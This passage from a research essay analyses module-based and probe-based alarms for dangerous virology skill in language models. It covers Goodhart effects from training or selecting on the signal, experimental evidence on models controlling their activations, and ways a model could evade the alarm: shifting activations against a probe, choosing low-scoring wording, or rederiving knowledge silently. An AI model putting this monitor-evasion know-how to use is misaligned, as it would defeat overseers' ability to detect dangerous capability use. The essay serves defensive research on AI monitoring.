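|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | −2 | 4 | 0.13 | 0.40 | 0.53 |
| Drop the skill | −2 | 0 | 2.13 | 0 | 2.13 |
| Move the skill | 2 | 0 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.13 |
| Weaken the measure (later layers amplify the module tenfold) | −2 | 0.4 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.17 |

Moving the skill gives the lowest total loss at any positive λ. Dropping it gives the highest, unless λ is large enough that making no change is worse.

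Training takes small steps and might never reach the best outcome, but in this model even the first step leads towards it. If p is the probability of the token, raising the rest of the network's term lowers the total at a rate of 1 − p, while raising the module's term lowers it at a rate of only 1 − p − λ. At the start these rates are 0.12 and 0.02, so training pushes the rest of the network to learn the token about six times as strongly as it pushes the module. Without the penalty, it would push both equally. Once p passes 90 per cent, the module's rate turns negative, and its term shrinks while the other keeps growing, until the rest of the network holds the skill alone.

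The toy model assumes that the rest of the network can learn the skill as easily as the module can, which is less realistic when the skill is a whole field of knowledge. The developer could also keep gradient routing on during this training, so that the rest of the network doesn't learn from labelled virology text. That would make it harder for training to move the skill out of the module, but training could still remove the skill or weaken the measure.

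A penalty on the ablation effect is worse, even though that measure is the hardest to fool. On text that the model is learning to predict, L is −ln p(on) and S is ln p(on) − ln p(off), so

total loss = −(1 − λ) ln p(on) − λ ln p(off)

The second term is the ordinary training loss of the ablated model. A developer who penalized the ablation effect on virology text would therefore teach virology to the rest of the network, which is what confinement is meant to prevent.

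A model can learn to evade a linear probe without moving the skill. The gradient of the probe's score with respect to the activations is w, so each training step pushes the activations directly against w. In the earlier example, w is (3, 4), b is −5 and the activations (3, 1) score 8. Moving them 2 units against w gives (1.8, −0.6), which scores −2. The task loss hardly changes if the later layers make little use of that direction. Layers that do use it may be able to learn to read the same information from another direction.

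| Way to lower the signal | Designated module | Linear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Drop the skill | Works, but raises the task loss | Works, but raises the task loss |
| Move the skill | The rest of the network has to learn it | Unnecessary, since changing the pattern is enough |
| Weaken the measure | Easy for activation size, harder for contribution, no obvious way for the ablation effect | Probably easy, since the probe reads one direction among thousands |

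*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* (Baldelli, Kozierok and colleagues, 2026) cites a 2025 finding that fine-tuning can teach models to evade activation monitors, including unfamiliar ones. Nobody appears to have tried this with a designated module. The comparison above suggests that a module would take more training to silence than a probe, but how much more depends on how quickly the rest of the network can learn the skill.

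### Does routing avoid Goodhart's problem?

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the observation that a measure tends to become unreliable once people use it as a target. For example, a low reading on S is informative until the penalty rewards it. Training then lowers the reading without producing what a low reading used to indicate.

Cloud and colleagues claim that their approach "avoids Goodharting" because it uses labels to decide which weights learn from an episode, without changing the training objective. Their evidence comes from the grid agent. The baseline put imperfect labels into the reward, and the agent exploited the flaws in them. Gradient routing used the same labels to decide whether the diamond module or the ghost module learned. With 5 per cent oversight, the diamond module performed about as well as other methods with six times as much.

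This is good evidence that routing can use scarce labels better than a reward does, at least on a small grid. But the modules were informative partly because of additions to the loss, namely an extra term for the gate in the grid and a penalty on the digit encoding.

The bigger problem is that the claim concerns how a module acquires its role, while an alarm depends on how people later use the module's activity. Routing avoids Goodhart's problem only to the extent that nothing rewards a particular reading. Adding S to the loss rewards particular readings, however the developer built the module.

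The signal doesn't have to be in the loss for this to happen. Suppose a developer trains 20 versions of the assistant and releases the one with the lowest module activity. Each version's reading is

reading = true use + error

Suppose true use of the skill and error in the alarm's reading vary independently between versions, each with a normal distribution and a standard deviation of 1 point. The lowest of 20 readings will be about 2.6 points below average, but only half of that, 1.3 points, will reflect less use of the skill. The other half will come from error. If every version has to serve the vaccine laboratory equally well, true use may hardly vary, and choosing the lowest-reading version will then mostly mean choosing the one with the least sensitive alarm.

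Discarding flagged runs can have the same effect as training against the alarm. Suppose the model succeeds at 1,000 virology tasks during reinforcement learning, and the alarm flags 950 of them. The developer discards those 950 runs to avoid training on them. Training then reinforces only the 50 virology successes that the alarm missed.

### Keeping the signal out of training

Watts and Sokol's warning never to penalize a model based on the monitor's readings is therefore too narrow. A developer also has to avoid using the readings to filter training runs, choose between versions, or tune settings such as the learning rate. The readings can also affect training through ordinary customer data. If the service blocks flagged answers and the developer later trains on conversations that customers rated highly, silent runs will be overrepresented among the virology conversations.

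Strict separation is hard to maintain because a developer who sees alarms rise after an update will want to respond. They can find the cause and fix it, for instance by removing a bad batch of data. But if they try one fix after another until the alarms stop, they are selecting on the signal again.

Keeping a second measure in reserve would partly solve this. The developer could monitor the module's contribution day to day and run ablation tests on a fixed set of requests only before release. If the contribution has fallen but the ablation effect hasn't, the contribution measure has probably stopped working. The ablation tests become less useful each time someone bases a decision on them, so the developer should count those decisions.

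One argument for putting the signal in the loss is that a penalty applied only to harmless text might make the module quieter there and so reduce false alarms. It would reward silence where the model doesn't need the skill, much as the extra term trained the gate in the grid. The danger is mislabelled text. If a classifier wrongly marks 1 per cent of 100 million virology tokens as harmless, the penalty will apply to a million tokens of virology, where it will reward silent runs, in which the model uses the skill while the module stays quiet. A developer who tried this would need to check that the module's activity on expert virology had not fallen as well.

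### What a model would need in order to evade the alarm

Even if developers keep the signal out of training, a model might lower it deliberately. To do so, it would need some knowledge of the monitor, enough control over its activations, a way to use the skill without the module, and a reason to evade the monitor.

Knowledge of the alarm is probably the easiest for a model to get. Published papers describe these alarms and may end up in the training text, a user can describe the alarm in a prompt, and blocked answers give some feedback. But a general description may be of little use, because a model can know that an alarm exists without being able to control what triggers it.

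The reason could be the model's own goal or an instruction. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, found that offering Claude models a reward for thinking about a word had much the same effect on their activations as telling them to do so. The experiments below all give the model a task of this kind, so they test whether it can alter its activations on request, not whether it would try to evade an alarm unprompted.

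A module should have a clear advantage over a probe here, because evading it requires another route to the skill. A model can evade a probe by changing a pattern and still use the skill, but if it quiets a module that really holds the skill, it loses what the module contributes. If the skill is well confined to the module and the module's activity is well measured, even a model with perfect control over its activations could do little more virology with the module quiet than with it ablated. Such control would matter mainly if the measure were poor or the rest of the network already contained enough virology knowledge.

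### How much control models have over their activations

Researchers have tested this with neurofeedback, a method borrowed from neuroscience. In the human version, a person sees a score computed from their brain activity and tries to change it.

Ji-An, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control of Their Internal Activations*, gave Llama and Qwen models up to 256 example sentences. Each was labeled 0 if the model's activations for it were low along a given direction, or 1 if they were high. The researchers asked the model to imitate one of the labels. Its activations shifted toward that label when it wrote its own sentence. The effect was much smaller, but still present, when the researchers supplied the sentence.

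Models could more easily control directions with a clear meaning, such as morality, and directions along which activations vary most. For each direction, Ji-An and colleagues compared the effect on the target with the average effect on other directions. The target moved more for directions ranked up to 32nd by variance, but not for those ranked 128th or lower. They estimate that models can control between 32 and 128 dimensions. The residual stream of Llama-3.1-8B, one of the models they tested, has 4,096. They suggest building monitors on directions that models control poorly, but they examined only the residual stream, not the outputs of individual components.

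*In-Context Neurofeedback* (Aoki, Takatsuki and colleagues, 2026) argues that these results may not require control. A model that has seen kind sentences labelled 1 and cruel ones labelled 0 can simply write something kind. Even when the sentence is supplied, the model's activations may reflect the kind sentence it was about to write.

In a stricter test, the model had to repeat one sentence for 50 turns and try to maximize a score without knowing how it was computed. In some sessions the score rewarded activations that a probe classified as, for example, positive in sentiment, and in others it rewarded the opposite. Of 120 comparisons, 45 showed a significant difference in the expected direction. But 24 of those 45 came from a single dataset of film-review sentences, and all the effects were small, with average probe readings less than half a standard deviation apart. Only half of the comparisons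 measured the model's activations, while the rest measured what it reported about the sentence.

To separate the two explanations, Baldelli and colleagues had one model write sentences and computed the score from another model's activations. Gemma-4-31B moved its own score by 24 points and Qwen3.5-27B by 11, on a scale where nearly all ordinary sentences fall within a range of 100. But both moved other models' scores by similar amounts. Apparently they had learned which sentences scored well, which doesn't require access to their own activations.

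The researchers then kept the sentence the same and compared sessions in which the model had to raise the score with sessions in which the model had to lower it. They did the same with monitors for deception, immoral actions and four other properties, using sentences that the monitors flagged.

| What the model had to do | Models tested | Models with a clear effect | Largest lasting gap between raising and lowering |
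|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat a fixed sentence, with 42 different scores | 10 | 3 | 1.8 points |
| Repeat a flagged sentence, with six safety monitors | 8 | 1 | About 1 point |
| Reason in writing first, then repeat the flagged sentence | 8 | 0 | None |

The models had a clear effect on the safety monitors only when raising the score. On average across the monitors, no model lowered it as instructed. Telling the models what a monitor detected and suggesting a strategy didn't help, and sometimes made them worse. They gained little from a description of a new monitor, which is evidence against these models evading monitors by choice. However, they had at most 32 billion weights, and Baldelli and colleagues don't rule out better control in larger models.

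The same experiment revealed another weakness in the monitors, whose scores on an unchanged sentence drifted by tens of points over a session, whether the feedback was real or random. An ordinary long conversation could therefore move a probe's score much further than any model moved it deliberately.

### Telling a model not to think about something

In another kind of experiment, the model gets no score. Lindsey asked Claude models to write a particular sentence while thinking about an unrelated word, such as "aquariums", or while not thinking about it. The activations matched the word most closely when the model was told to think about it, but even when it was told not to, they matched more closely than when the word wasn't mentioned. All the models Lindsey tested showed the basic effect, and *Intentional Control of Internal States in Gemma 3 27B* found a weaker version in an open model.

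*Measuring Activation Control in LLMs* turned this into a benchmark with 50 sentences and ten concepts. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is full control, 25 models scored between 0.06 and 0.54. Llama-3.1-8B, one of the smallest and oldest models, scored highest, so control doesn't seem to simply increase with ability. Most models could think about a concept more or less intensely on request. The researchers point out that a model that can do this might be able to hold a concept just below a probe's threshold.

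The benchmark also found limits that matter for a module. No model could confine a concept to a particular layer when asked. Telling a model not to think about bread only returned its activations to their level when nobody mentioned bread. For a sentence about a crowded bus, that level is already low enough to get past most probes for bread, because the sentence doesn't involve bread.

*The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026) found more of the forbidden concept left in the activations than the benchmark did. The concept was harder to recover than when the text mentioned it without forbidding it, but much easier than when it was absent. The two results may be compatible, because the benchmark measured only one direction for each concept. A commenter on the benchmark suggested that "don't think about bread" might produce a representation of avoiding bread in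 another direction, which a monitor that reads only the original direction would miss. The commenter also questioned whether any of this is control, since different instructions may simply produce different representations of the task. That distinction matters less to a developer, because a probe can fail either way.

### How far this is from silencing a module

In all these experiments, the model can change its activations without losing anything the task requires. For example, it can copy a sentence about a bus equally well whether or not it represents aquariums. But to use virology without the module showing it, a model has to lower the module's contribution, which its answer depends on. The module's normal level during an expert answer is 8, not 0.4, so returning to normal would not hide the model's use of virology.

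The measured effects are also small. A gap of 1.8 points is less than 2 per cent of the range that covers nearly all ordinary sentences. The scale isn't comparable with module activity, but in the running example the model would have to bring a reading of 8 below 6. It would also have to control one particular component, and models in the benchmark couldn't even target a layer.

The results for models that write their own sentences are less reassuring. A real assistant can change its activations much more by choosing its words than by any internal effort. To do this, it needs only some experience of which approaches score low, not access to its own activations. An assistant that explains a virology problem in terms of general chemistry might activate the virology module less. Whether the answer would still be good depends on what knowledge the rest of the network holds.

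Researchers could test whether a modular model can use a dangerous skill while keeping the module built to hold it quiet. They would first have the model reproduce the same correct virology answer with and without an instruction to keep the module quiet, so that any difference in the module's contribution would come from internal control. They could then let the model write its own answers and record the module's activity and the answers' quality. If quality fell along with activity, that would support the claim that the skill needs the module.

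### Working out the answer in writing

A model that can't or doesn't use its virology module may still be able to work out the missing knowledge from general biology. It doesn't need to control its activations to evade the module this way, and it may not be doing so deliberately. A model that reasons well might do this whenever the module is weak.

Rederiving the missing knowledge takes a lot of words. In the earlier ten-step task, better reasoning on the two virology steps raised the success rate without the module from about 3 to 33 per cent. Suppose that reasoning takes 2,000 tokens per step, or 4,000 tokens of virology in total. If someone reading the reasoning catches 90 per cent of such runs, the chance of an unnoticed success falls back to about 3 per cent. A commenter on the forum post by Roland and colleagues adds that making a model rederive knowledge at least takes more computation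 than letting it learn the subject in training.

Each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so pages of virology reasoning might activate the module, just as a virology abstract in the prompt might. Reasoning written in general biology terms would be less likely to activate it. Nobody seems to have measured either case.

Monitoring the model's written reasoning and monitoring the module should therefore complement each other. A model that uses virology knowledge from training can reason briefly but needs the module, while a model without that knowledge has to derive it at length. The combination fails if the model can derive the knowledge without writing out the steps.

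A standard transformer limits how long a silent derivation can be. At each layer, attention reads only what earlier tokens computed in the layer below, so a model with 40 layers can run at most 40 layers of computation in sequence before some result has to pass through a written token. Filler tokens allow more calculations in parallel but don't lengthen the chain. However, the written tokens could carry intermediate results in a form that a reader doesn't recognize, and a design that feeds activations back into the network would not have this limit.

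Models can already do some work without writing it out. Anthropic describes a set of internal patterns in Claude, each linked to a word, that let the model represent a concept without writing it. Baldelli and colleagues mention a model that kept a correct count of the characters in each line of a passage when asked to count silently. Both tasks are much simpler than working out why a virology experiment failed. But OpenAI reported reduced monitorability in September 2026, so someone who reads the written reasoning may catch less than before.

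If the rest of the network could derive virology from general biology without writing out the steps, neither the module nor the text would reveal it. A linear probe on the residual stream might still detect it, because a probe isn't tied to one source of the skill. That would depend on whether derived virology produces the same activation pattern as virology recalled from training.
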